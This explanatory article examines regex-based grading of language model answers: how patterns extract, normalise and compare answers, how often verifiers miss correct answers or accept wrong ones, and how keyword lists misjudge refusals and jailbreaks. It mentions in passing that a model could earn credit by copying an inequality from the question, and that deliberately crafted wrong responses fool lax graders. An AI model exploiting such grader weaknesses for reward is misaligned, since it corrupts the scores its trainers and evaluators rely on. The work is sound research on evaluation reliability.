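# Regex-based parsing of language model outputs: missed matches, false positives and use as reward signals

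## How does a program find and score a model's answer?

Regex-based parsing is an automated way to grade language models' answers. A program uses a regular expression (regex), a formal pattern such as "Answer:" followed by a number, to search the model's response for an answer, then compares what it finds with a stored reference answer. Researchers use this method during training and on benchmarks, the question sets used to measure and rank models. It costs almost nothing per response and always gives the same text the same grade, but it can mark correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. Most of the evidence about these mistakes comes from mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and from open models, which anyone can download and run.

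*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences held between 2018 and 2024. Exact matching, which gives credit only when the answer equals the reference, was by far the most common metric. It was used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks, and 40.7% used nothing else. Language models judged answers in 17.1% of the benchmarks, and human raters did so in 13.0%. The review did not count how many benchmarks used a regex to find the answer.

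A parser is the part of a scoring program that finds the answer in the model's text and converts it to a form the program can compare. Multiple-choice questions can be scored without one. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025) explains that an evaluator can skip the text and look at the probability the model assigns to each option. But most evaluators now prompt models to reason in writing before they choose, because this makes the answers more accurate, and a parser must then find the choice within that writing. *xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) objects that the probability method ignores the reasoning, and so may not give the answer the model would have reached. Open arithmetic questions also need a parser, because they have no options to compare.

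### Reading a pattern

GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, has a question about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs at a market. It asks how many dollars she makes each day, and the reference answer is 18. Suppose that a model's response ends like this:

`so she makes $18 a day. **Answer: $18.00** (about 126 per week)`

A human marker would give the line full credit. Whether a program does too depends on the pattern it searches for. Following these patterns requires only a little notation.

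Most characters in a regex are literals, which match themselves, so `####` matches four hash signs. Square brackets mark a character class, which matches any one of the characters inside, so `[0-9.,]` matches a digit, a full stop or a comma. A plus sign after the class matches a run of one or more such characters. A caret at the start of a class reverses it, so `[^ ]+` matches a run of anything except spaces. Round brackets mark a capture group, the part of the match that the program keeps. The pattern `Answer: ([^ ]+)` finds the word "Answer:" in the response above and keeps `$18.00**`. Without the round brackets, the pattern scorer in Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares the full match with the reference, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*. In this example, it would compare `Answer: $18.00**` with `18`.

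Anchors tie a match to a place: `^` to the start of the text, `$` to its end. If the pattern became `Answer: ([^ ]+)$`, it would match nothing here, because the remark about the week follows the answer. (A literal dollar sign needs a backslash in front of it, an easy thing to forget in a benchmark full of prices.)

Small differences in which characters a pattern accepts also affect what it captures. lm-evaluation-harness' *Filters*, the documentation page of a widely used evaluation program, gives two patterns for finding the number after "The answer is". On the sentence "The answer is 18.", the pattern ending in `[0-9\.\,]+` captures `18.`, including the full stop, while the other captures `18` because it requires the last captured character to be a digit.

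A pattern may also match several times, so the program needs a rule for choosing one match. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) takes the first match in the last block of text. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) takes the last match on its multiple-choice questions. Taking the last match suits models that reason before giving an answer, but it fails when they write more after the answer. In the egg response, a program that takes the last number would extract 126.

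### Extraction, normalisation, comparison

A program scores a response in three steps. It extracts the answer, normalises it by rewriting it in a standard form, and compares the result with the reference answer.

| Extraction rule | Extracted | After cleaning | Same text as "18"? | Same number as 18? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number after `####` | nothing | – | no | no |
| Last number in the text | `126` | `126` | no | no |
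| From "Answer:" to the next space | `$18.00**` | `18.00` | no | yes |

The GSM8K grading code in XTuner, a toolkit for training models, uses both of the first two rules. Its strict method requires four hash signs followed by a number, while its flexible method takes the last number it finds. Both search only the final 300 characters, because searching very long strings can be slow. The flexible method also has to skip stray full stops, because its pattern matches a lone full stop as a number.

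Normalisation mostly means deleting words and symbols. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* keeps whatever follows the last equals sign, strips spaces and dollar signs, and removes several dozen words and symbols that its programmers had presumably seen in answers, such as "dollars", "mph", "degrees", "students" and "childrentickets". It also removes commas from whole numbers, but not asterisks or trailing zeros. Its "Answer:" pattern captures the whole rest of the line, so the egg response becomes `18.00**(about126perweek)`, which doesn't match `18`. Even if the model had stopped after "$18.00", the result would have been `18.00`, and the code would still have marked the correct answer wrong.

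Comparison can be looser than that. According to UK AISI, Inspect's numeric option strips currency symbols, thousands separators and the formatting marks `*` and `_` before comparing numbers, so `$18.00**` matches 18. Inspect also has a much looser scorer that checks whether the reference occurs anywhere in the output. It would accept the egg response, but also one that concluded 180, because 180 contains 18.

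Fractions, equations and intervals need symbolic comparison, in which the program converts both answers into mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equivalent. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* documents errors in finding, converting and comparing answers. People reading a score cannot always tell which comparison method was used. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math* compares answers symbolically if the Math-Verify library is installed and otherwise compares them as text, so the same response could pass on one computer and fail on another.

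The last operation is averaging. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Memes in LLMs*, write the grader as a function *J* that takes a model's output *o* and the reference answer *y* and returns 1 or 0. Accuracy over *n* questions is then

accuracy = (1/*n*) × Σ *J*(*oᵢ*, *yᵢ*).

Some programs allow more than two verdicts. UK AISI's *custom scorers* lists Inspect's default values, which are 1.0 for correct, 0.5 for partial, and 0.0 for incorrect or no answer. Inspect then averages these values. Other programs take a vote among several answers before scoring. One configuration in the lm-evaluation-harness documentation samples 64 responses to each question, extracts an answer from each and scores the most common one. Because extraction happens before the vote, 18 and 18.00 would count as different answers unless a cleaning step in between made them match.

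### Format contracts

Every parser requires a particular answer format, its format contract, whether or not the prompt states it. Four contracts cover much of current practice.

The hash signs come from GSM8K. Mathematics benchmarks more often use `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around the final result. NVIDIA's *Math (natural language)* describes a default that takes the last box in the response. Boxes are awkward for a regex because their contents can also contain braces. In `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, a pattern that stopped at the first closing brace would cut the fraction short. The NVIDIA and PyTorch programs count opening and closing braces to find where the box ends. Multiple-choice benchmarks tend to use a closing phrase, "the answer is (X)". The fourth contract puts the answer between `<answer>` and `</answer>` tags.

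The same benchmark can come with different instructions for formatting the answer. The version of GSM8K that EvalScope documents asks for the answer in a box rather than after hash signs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared the prompts that four popular code libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Two prompts tell the model to end with a line containing "Answer:" and a letter. A third asks for the letter without specifying the wording around it, and the fourth lists the options and invites the model to think step by step, without mentioning format. A model given the fourth prompt has to produce the required format from habit or by following examples. Even one model's habits can vary between questions. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows the same model putting its answer in a box on one question and writing out the option's text instead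 of its letter on others.

### When the first pattern fails

Programmers therefore stack patterns in order, from strict to loose. *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025), a test of spatial reasoning, tries answer tags first, then boxes, then phrases such as "final answer is" and a bare "option" plus a letter. The GSM8K scorer in NVIDIA's evaluation toolkit tries the hash signs, then a box, then the last number in the response. It reports separately whether it could parse the response and whether the answer was correct. For the egg problem, it would report a successful parse and a wrong answer, since 126 is a valid number. A count of parse failures, responses from which the parser extracts no usable answer, would miss this error.

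Most models rarely need the later patterns, but a few need them often. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested 13 open models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question. They asked the models to write out the chosen option in full and adapted the benchmark's usual patterns to match. For most models, the first pattern was enough in over 95% of outputs, and the highest share was 99.75%. For DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, it was enough in only 72.75%, and 17.09% of outputs reached the last rule, which takes the final sentence. Nowak and colleagues read the outputs by hand and traced the failures of the two DeepSeek models mainly to formatting, such as missing spaces.

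Other fallbacks don't look for a closing phrase. The parser in *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026) counts every free-standing A, B, C and D and picks the most frequent. It marks ties and empty results as ambiguous, which people then check by hand. The multilingual study mentioned above passes the response to a small language model when its regex finds nothing.

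If every rule fails, the program can mark the response wrong, drop the question from the average, or guess. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect marks a response without the expected pattern incorrect, records "invalid_response_format" as the reason, and keeps the response in the denominator. The standard scoring code for MMLU-Pro picks an option at random, as Nowak and colleagues note. These policies give different scores for identical outputs. Suppose the program extracts answers from 90 of 100 responses, and 54 of those answers are correct. Marking the other ten responses wrong gives 54%, dropping them gives 60%, and guessing among ten options gives 55% on average. Guessing keeps every response in the denominator but credits some by chance. If it had replaced the final-sentence rule for that DeepSeek model, it would have credited about 1.7% of all outputs this way.

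### One verdict, two uses

An automatic grader that marks responses correct or incorrect, whether by rules or with a model, is a verifier. Its result can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which makes rewarded responses more likely. The NVIDIA code returns the same result under two names, "score" for the reward and "acc" for the accuracy. The file adapts code from a training library, and its copyright notice lists EleutherAI, the group behind the evaluation harness, alongside ByteDance and NVIDIA. Training code sometimes also rewards correct formatting. By default, PyTorch's version gives 1.0 for a correct answer and 0.1 for a wrong one inside valid answer tags.

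### Counting the errors

A missed match, or false negative, is a correct response that the program scores as wrong. A false positive is a wrong response that it scores as correct. The egg response is a missed match under all three extraction rules if the program compares text. A response that concluded 20 and then mentioned 18 in a closing remark would be a false positive under the last-number rule. To count these errors, someone has to determine independently which responses are correct, usually by reading them. The invented counts below are for a model that answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly.

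| | Scored as correct | Scored as wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response is correct | 540 | 60 (missed matches) | 600 |
| Response is wrong | 8 (false positives) | 392 | 400 |
| Total | 548 | 452 | 1,000 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that the program scores as wrong, here 60 of 600, or 10%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it scores as correct, here 8 of 400, or 2%. Recall is 1 minus the FNR, the share of correct responses that the program scores as correct, here 540 of 600, or 90%. Precision is the share of responses scored as correct that are actually correct, here 540 of 548, or 98.5%.

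The model's true accuracy is 60% and its recorded accuracy 54.8%. With *a* for the true accuracy, the general relation is

recorded accuracy = *a* × (1 − FNR) + (1 − *a*) × FPR.

The two rates have different denominators, so the same parser can understate one model's accuracy and overstate another's even if both rates stay fixed. If a weak model answers only 100 of the 1,000 questions correctly, the parser credits 90 of those answers and 18 of the 900 wrong responses. Precision falls to 83%. The recorded accuracy is 10.8%, slightly above the true 10%, whereas the strong model's recorded accuracy was five points too low.

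## Why do parsers miss correct answers?

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the mathematics parser for its Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models, and published examples of correct answers that the old parser had missed. The mathematics test used the 1,324 hardest problems from MATH, a collection of high-school and university-level questions, and each prompt contained five worked examples. To get credit, a model had to end its response with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The old parser extracted the text in place of [ANSWER], converted it to a mathematical expression with the algebra library SymPy, and compared the result with the reference answer. It missed correct answers at each of these steps.

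| Step that failed | Answer, or pair of answers | Old parser's result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | `Concluding he has \boxed{5} cars` | nothing |
| Extraction | `So it's \frac{1}{9}` | nothing |
| Conversion | `(- \infty, -14) \cup (-3, \infty)` | nothing |
| Conversion | `100%` | nothing |
| Conversion | `2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0` | `0` |
| Comparison | `1/3` and `0.333333` | not equal |
| Comparison | `k = 1` and `1` | not equal |

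In the first two rows, the program never checked the mathematics because its search found nothing. Both responses contain the answer but not the closing sentence the search requires. DeepSeek's models typically put their answers in boxes, and the old parser could not extract answers from them. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes another older grader, which rejects `\boxed{f(x) = 2x}` when the reference answer is `f(x) = 2x`.

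Conversion is the part of normalisation that turns text into an expression, and it fails when the text contains something the program has no rule for. The old parser had no rules for intervals, matrices or the percent sign, among other things. It converted only part of the equation in the fifth row and then compared the value 0, another error that a count of parse failures would not include.

Comparison can fail even when the program has parsed both answers correctly. Some of these failures are easy to fix. For example, a rounding rule is enough to match 0.333333 with 1/3. Others need information from the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a problem that asks for an angle. The reference answer is π/4 and the model wrote 45°, the same angle, but a program given only the two answers cannot determine that π/4 is in radians. In another of the paper's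 examples, the reference answer is `C_n^4`, the number of ways to choose four things from *n*, and the model wrote the formula out in full as *n*(*n*−1)(*n*−2)(*n*−3)/24.

A response that is cut off before its answer causes a parse failure but not a missed match, because it contains no answer for a better pattern to find. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the open model Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions with different limits on response length. With a limit of 256 tokens (the word fragments that models write in), 59.2% of responses hit the limit and the model scored 51.55%. At 1,024 tokens, only 0.2% hit the limit and the score was 93.18%.

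Verma also kept one set of responses fixed and changed only the extraction rule. A rule that required a number after four hash signs marked 1,159 responses correct, while a rule that took the last number marked 1,192 correct. Most of the 33 extra responses are probably correct answers that the first rule missed, but the second rule also produces false positives, so 33 is not an exact count of missed matches.

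### Which mismatches are common?

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked for missed matches in real responses. They collected four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems from a small open DeepSeek model and scored them with Prime Verifier, a rule-based program that researchers often use in training. About 226,000 responses contained a boxed answer that the program scored as wrong. Two language models then regraded these responses, and both judged the answer correct in 87,000, or 38.5% of them, which the researchers counted as missed matches. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with the models on one.

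That 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract gives it as a share of all the model's responses. It isn't an FNR either, because it leaves out the correct responses that the program accepted. The model wrote about a million responses in total. If most of the responses outside the rejected group were correct and accepted, the FNR was nearer 10%. This rough estimate is close to a figure in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors. The review cites a rule-based checker that produced 10.4% false negatives on a 500-problem version of MATH.

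Xu and colleagues sorted the missed matches into seven classes with 31 subtypes, using a language model to assign the labels. The most common cause was ordinary language in the reference answer or the response. For example, the reference answer might be `1,3` where the model wrote "1 and 3", or `16,3,1,1` where the model wrote `w=16, d=3, a=1, b=1`. Formatting came second, with differences as small as a missing space or `+\infty` in place of `\infty`. Differences in notation, such as `2:1` against `2/1`, came third. The harder cases, in which a program has to prove that two algebraic expressions are equal, were less common than any of these.

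Not everyone would call all of these answers correct. The classification counts 1.3% as a match for 1.27%, which depends on how much precision the question required, and the inequality `k < -5` as a match for the interval `(-\infty, -5)`. Math-Verify, the library that replaced the leaderboard's old parser, deliberately rejects an inequality when the reference answer is an interval. Hugging Face's *Math-Verify* documentation explains that a model asked to solve an inequality could otherwise copy it from the question and get credit. The library does accept an interval when the reference answer is an inequality, and an option makes it accept both directions. One study can therefore count a response as a missed match while another counts the same response as correctly rejected.

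Xu and colleagues kept only responses with a box, so their count leaves out most extraction failures. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured losses before and after extraction for 36 open models on 15 tasks. They told every model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, then compared regex-based scores with the verdicts of a language model. Those verdicts matched human judgments 97.5% of the time on a sample of 3,212 annotations.

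Whether correct answers were lost in parsing or in matching against the reference depended on the model and the task. On open-ended mathematics, Llama-3 70B scored 30.4 points too low, and parse failures accounted for 29.0 of those points. The parser failed on more than 60% of the model's mathematics responses, so fewer than half of the responses it couldn't parse seem to have been correct. Gemma-3 27B scored 28.7 points too low on questions about a passage of text, but almost none of that gap came from parse failures. The Gemma models followed the format, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that the models' answers were often too wordy to match the reference.

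### Rewriting the reference answer

Studies of real responses need someone to decide which answers are correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoids this step by rewriting the reference answer without changing its meaning. For example, if `\frac{1}{2}` is correct, then so is `\frac{1}{2}` followed by a full stop, and a verifier that rejects the second version has made an error. Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing.

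The audit used 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,990 came from GSM8K, MATH and another mathematics dataset. Xin generated the other 2,000 because sets and intervals made up only 0.1% of the answers in those datasets. The audit applied 43 transformations to the answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifier implementations. Some transformations preserved an answer's meaning, some changed it, and others, such as adding a box or a unit, produced answers that a verifier should accept only if it is specified to accept that format.

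Two of the implementations were configurations of Math-Verify, one looking for LaTeX (typesetting commands such as `\frac`) and the other for plain expressions such as `1/2`. The third was a text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project. The fourth was a cascade that compared answers first as text, then as numbers, and finally as symbolic expressions. Xin scored each implementation only on the kinds of answer it was meant to handle.

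| Implementation | Equivalent pairs tested | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The last two columns separate wrong verdicts from missing ones, which an overall error rate would combine. The normaliser always returned a verdict, but it was sometimes wrong. The cascade was right about every equivalent pair it judged, but it crashed or gave no verdict on one pair in eight. It failed this way on every unreduced fraction, such as 2/4 for 1/2, and these made up just over half of the pairs without a verdict. A model would usually get no credit in either case, but the cascade needs to handle more kinds of input, while the normaliser needs better rules for equality.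 Missing verdicts can also hide problems with wrong answers. A verifier that crashed on every wrong answer would accept none of them, so its FPR of 0% would look perfect if missing verdicts weren't reported separately.

The four acceptance rates cover different sets of pairs, as the second column shows, although Xin describes the 41.3-point spread between them as a result on identical inputs. The ranking also depends on the 2,000 generated answers. Without them, the normaliser's acceptance rate falls to 87.8%, slightly below the cascade's 88.3%, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates shrinks to about 31 points.

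The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the 31,266 equivalent pairs, but 8,313 of those pairs are outside the plain-expression configuration's contract. The audit's tables imply that the configurations disagreed on about a third of the remaining pairs. That is still a large difference between two settings of one library, and papers seldom report which setting they used. The default is also unclear, because Xin says it is the LaTeX configuration, whereas Hugging Face says it is both extractors together, a combination that the audit did not test.

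Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's failures. A full stop or a line break after `\frac{1}{2}` made both Math-Verify configurations reject the answer. Hugging Face had earlier reported that one evaluation program accepted only about 94% of its own reference answers, and had blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX. Xin concludes that most of the problem is much simpler and easier to fix.

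The 93.0% partly reflects the choice of tests, however. About half of the equivalent pairs tested whitespace or punctuation, and the LaTeX configuration rejected 37.2% of those. It rejected a similar share of the rewritten sets, 37.5%, but the audit had only 634 of them. Some of the line-break failures may come from how the audit passed its strings to the library. Math-Verify reads LaTeX only inside markers such as dollar signs, and a pair of single dollar signs must be on the same line. A line break between them could therefore keep the library from finding the expression.

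The audit therefore shows which strings can make a verifier fail, but not how many correct answers a benchmark loses. Models do not use all 43 kinds of rewrite equally often, and Xin did not score or train any models. Xin suggests that the results are a lower bound on the errors on real responses. That would not hold if models rarely write the strings that fail, and Math-Verify does much better in tests on real responses.

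### Real responses and stronger models

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two responses to each question from open models, for a total of 8,000 responses. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each answer matched the reference answer. They then ran three rule-based verifiers on the responses from one of the stronger models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and later repeated the test on a dataset of general science questions.

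Precision was about 99% or higher on all four mathematics datasets, so a match almost always meant a correct answer. Recall was lower:

| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Mathematics average | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% | 47% |

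The paper's main figure, an average recall of 86%, is for the VERL verifier, which mainly compares text and cannot interpret LaTeX. The other two verifiers missed about half as many correct answers. All three did worst on general science, where answers are more varied and less structured, and programs written for numbers and formulas have few rules for handling them.

These figures depend on GPT-4o's labels. Two people checked 1,000 of them, and agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). If GPT-4o sometimes labelled wrong answers as correct, the true recall was higher than the table shows. GPT-4o's prompt contained an extracted answer instead of the full response, so the figures mostly describe normalisation and comparison, and would leave out correct answers that extraction missed.

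Recall fell as the answering models grew stronger. For Math-Verify, it averaged 92% on the responses of the two DeepSeek reasoning models, well below its recall on weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the questions that only the stronger models can solve, which tend to have complicated answers. Suppose, for example, that a verifier accepts 98% of correct whole numbers but only 70% of correct formulas. A weak model correctly answers 500 questions with whole-number answers and 50 with formulas, and the verifier accepts 525 of the 550, or 95%. A strong model correctly answers 550 with whole numbers and 300 with formulas. Because formulas make up more of its correct answers, the same verifier accepts only 749 of the 850, or 88%.

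Gupta and Joshi cite a similar pattern in a different sort of grader, a verifier that works without a reference answer. It rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, against 0.6% for the easiest quarter. The explanation may not account for the whole decline in Huang and colleagues' test, though, because the DeepSeek models also write much longer reasoning than the weaker models, and the test did not separate response style from question difficulty.

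As models get larger, their answers can become easier to extract even as they become harder to compare with the reference answer. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that larger models generally made fewer formatting errors, though Llama-3 70B's mathematics responses were a striking exception. But even the most capable systems can be graded wrongly when their answers are well formatted. According to Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, for a test in which AI agents reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with new supporting software, especially once people had corrected a few grading errors by hand. The organisers then declared the benchmark solved.

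### Should a format failure count?

When another program will use a model's output, it is reasonable to count a response that ignores the required format as a failure, whatever its answer. An accounting system that accepts only a bare number can't use "about $18". Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues consider following a format an important ability in its own right, particularly for producing structured output. Training can be another reason to be strict. Math-Verify can repair malformed LaTeX, for example by reading `frac13` as 1/3, but Hugging Face recommends switching such repairs off when the verdict is used as a reward, so that the model learns to write valid LaTeX.

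The objection is weaker when the score is supposed to measure something else. Suppose one model solves 60% of the problems and always uses the required format, while another solves 80% but uses the format only three-quarters of the time. If formatting is unrelated to correctness, both score 60%. Someone choosing a model for mathematics would want to know that the second is better at it, and could probably fix its formatting with a clearer prompt or a better parser. Hugging Face made much the same point about its old leaderboard, where the aim was to measure mathematical ability.

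It also matters whether the model could have known the rule. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends that everything a grader checks should be clear from the task description. It gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out technical tasks on a computer. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can fail through no fault of its own. By this standard, a model given the GPQA-Diamond prompt that doesn't mention a format hasn't failed to follow instructions if the parser misses its answer. The old leaderboard is a harder case because its prompts showed the format in five examples. A person might copy the closing sentence, or might reasonably take the examples as a guide to the mathematics and not to the wording.

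Parsers can miss correct answers even when a model follows a clearly stated format. The Gemma models followed the format but still lost most of their points on passage questions. One response that Hugging Face published used the leaderboard's closing sentence, including "I hope it is correct", and gave the equation `2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0`, but the old parser extracted 0 as the answer.

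## Why do parsers accept wrong answers or detect behaviour that is not there?

A parser accepts a wrong answer when the text it extracts matches the reference answer but the model's actual answer is different. Each invented response below is wrong, but the rule beside it extracts the text of the reference answer.

| Wrong response | Extraction rule | Extracted |
|---|---|---|
| `She has 18 eggs left, so she makes $36` | First number in the response | `18` |
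| `A closer look rules them all out` | Last free-standing capital from A to J | `A` |
| `The answer is 18 or 20` | First number after "The answer is" | `18` |
| `It can't be option B` | "option" plus a letter | `B` |
| `Answer: 18. No, I miscounted, so 36` | First number after "Answer:" | `18` |
| `Don't send {"to": "Ana"} yet` | First JSON object | `{"to": "Ana"}` |

The rule that takes the first number doesn't check whether that number is the model's conclusion. Worked solutions contain many numbers, and one of them may equal the reference answer by coincidence. For *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote wrong responses to simple arithmetic problems that were designed to fool a careless grader. A grader that looked for the first number anywhere accepted about 100 of 120. When Ray required a marker such as "Final answer:", it accepted 28. Because Ray designed the responses to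 cause these errors, the rates don't show how often models write such responses.

The capital-letter rule comes from MMLU-Pro. Nowak and colleagues quote the benchmark's fallback pattern, which takes the last standalone letter from A to J. The pattern also matches the article "A" at the start of a sentence and the pronoun "I", so either can be misread as an option. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* mentions a similar last-capital-letter rule in common evaluation software. If a test spreads its correct answers evenly over ten options, about one in ten of these misreadings is marked correct by luck. The rest are marked wrong, and some of those are missed matches, because the model may have chosen correctly but written the option's text instead of its letter.

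Letters inside the options can cause the same confusion. If option C is "Vitamin A deficiency" and the response gives that text as its answer, a parser looking for a label might extract "A". The scoring code for *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, therefore compares the response with the full text of every option before it looks for a label.

A model can also hedge with an answer like "18 or 20". A teacher wouldn't accept this, but a program that keeps only the first number ignores the 20. *SpatialViz-Bench* gives credit only if the extracted text contains exactly one option letter. Ray added a check for contradictory final answers, but it removed none of the 28 remaining errors in the arithmetic test. Those disappeared only when Ray tightened the numeric tolerance.

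Parsers accept negated and withdrawn answers because a pattern matches words regardless of the sentence around them. A pattern that looks for "option B" matches both "I choose option B" and "It can't be option B". Taking the last match instead of the first would not help with the withdrawn 18, because the model corrected itself without writing "Answer:" again.

JSON is a structured text format with named fields, and models often use it to request an action from another program, such as sending an email. Ray tested a grader on 500 wrong requests. When the grader checked only that the required fields were present, it accepted 437. Checks on the tool's name and the field values cut this to 187, and checks for extra and duplicate fields cut it to 62. The grader rejected the last 62 only when it required the whole response to be a JSON object, with no text around it. Whether those 62 count as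 errors depends on the format the application requires. Some applications extract the object from the surrounding text and act on it, so accepting these responses at least matches what those applications would do.

### An error that depends on the size of the answer

Programs that compare numbers usually allow a small difference, so that 0.33333 can match 1/3. A relative tolerance sets the allowed difference as a share of the reference answer. The cascade in Xin's audit uses a relative tolerance of 1 in 10,000 when it compares answers as numbers. At that step it accepts an answer if

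|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|.

For a reference answer of 500, the allowed difference is 0.05, so 501 fails. For 10,000 it is 1, so 10,001 passes. For a million it is 100, and the program accepts any whole number from 999,900 to 1,000,100. Xin tested the cascade on answers that were wrong by exactly one:

| Reference answer | Off-by-one answers judged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10,000 | 1,081 | 0 |
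| 10,000 or more | 206 | 206 |
| All | 1,287 | 206 (16.0%) |

The program accepted either all off-by-one answers or none, depending on the size of the reference answer, so the 16.0% average is just the share of large numbers in Xin's test set. The rate would be zero on a benchmark of school arithmetic with small answers and could be close to 100% on one about city populations. The error is systematic, meaning that it depends on a feature of the question or response, and an average is a poor guide to such errors on any other set of questions.

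A smaller tolerance would move the threshold without removing it. It would also make the program reject more rounded answers, and it already rejects 0.333 for 1/3 because the two differ by 1 part in 1,000. Whole numbers usually need an exact comparison, while decimals need a tolerance based on the precision the question requires. The other three implementations in the audit rejected every off-by-one answer at every size.

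### Looser and stricter patterns

In the earlier invented example, a program missed 60 of 600 correct responses and accepted 8 of 400 wrong ones. Suppose a programmer adds a fallback that takes the last number in the response whenever the main pattern finds nothing. The fallback recovers 45 of the missed matches but also accepts 12 more wrong responses.

| | Main pattern only | With the fallback |
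|---|---|---|
| Missed matches | 60 (FNR 10%) | 15 (FNR 2.5%) |
| False positives | 8 (FPR 2%) | 20 (FPR 5%) |
| Recorded accuracy (true accuracy 60%) | 54.8% | 60.5% |

Removing the fallback would reverse both changes. With the fallback, the recorded accuracy is almost exactly right, but only because the remaining errors nearly cancel out. The program still misgrades 35 responses, and the recorded accuracy would be further off for a model with a different mix of right and wrong answers.

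The trade-off is this simple only when the looser rule runs after the stricter one has failed. If it replaces the stricter rule, it can misread responses that the program used to read correctly. Verma tried a third extraction rule, which accepted loose phrases and equals signs, on the fixed set of GSM8K responses. It often captured a number from the middle of the working, so it missed hundreds more correct answers than the rule that required hash signs. It marked 54.59% of the responses correct, against 87.87% for the stricter rule.

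Tightening a rule doesn't always make it reject more correct answers either. Ray ran two existing tools on the same 100 responses, of which 40 were correct. Math-Verify accepted all 40, along with 10 wrong ones. A stricter checker built on the SymPy library accepted only the 40 correct ones. However, it could parse only 76 of the responses, against 90 for Math-Verify, so it might well miss correct answers in formats that Ray didn't include. The 10 wrong responses that Math-Verify accepted gave the reference value in ordinary prose, without the final-answer marker that Ray's format contract requires, and a more lenient contract might accept some of them.

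### Detecting refusals by keyword

Researchers also use patterns to detect behaviour, most often refusal. They list phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and count a response as a refusal if it contains or begins with one of them. There is no reference answer to compare against, so the match alone determines the label. But a model can refuse without using a listed phrase ("That's a question for your doctor"), or apologise and then help. It can also give an answer too vague to use, which counts as compliance when researchers treat everything except a refusal that way.

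Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, tested whether models refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about killing time at an airport. They labelled the responses by hand and also tried detecting refusals by matching a list of opening phrases. When a user asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 began its answer with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", and the matching method counted this as a refusal. It found refusals in 13.2% of GPT-4's responses to safe prompts, while people found full or partial refusals in 8.4%. On unsafe prompts, it found refusals in only 7.5% of one Mistral model's responses, while people found them in 36%. On the safe prompts, it still ranked the five model set-ups in the same order as the human labels did.

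Researchers also use refusal lists to study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. They count any response without a refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared one such list with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses, and the two agreed on 56.0% of them. The list missed 9.1% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 64.2% of the other responses as successes.

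Those rates imply about 122 false positives among 190 responses. But 100 of the 300 responses were benign examples from XSTest, and a classifier that looks for refusal phrases labels any helpful answer to a harmless question as a jailbreak. Much of the 64.2% false positive rate may therefore come from using a test for refusal to judge whether content is harmful.

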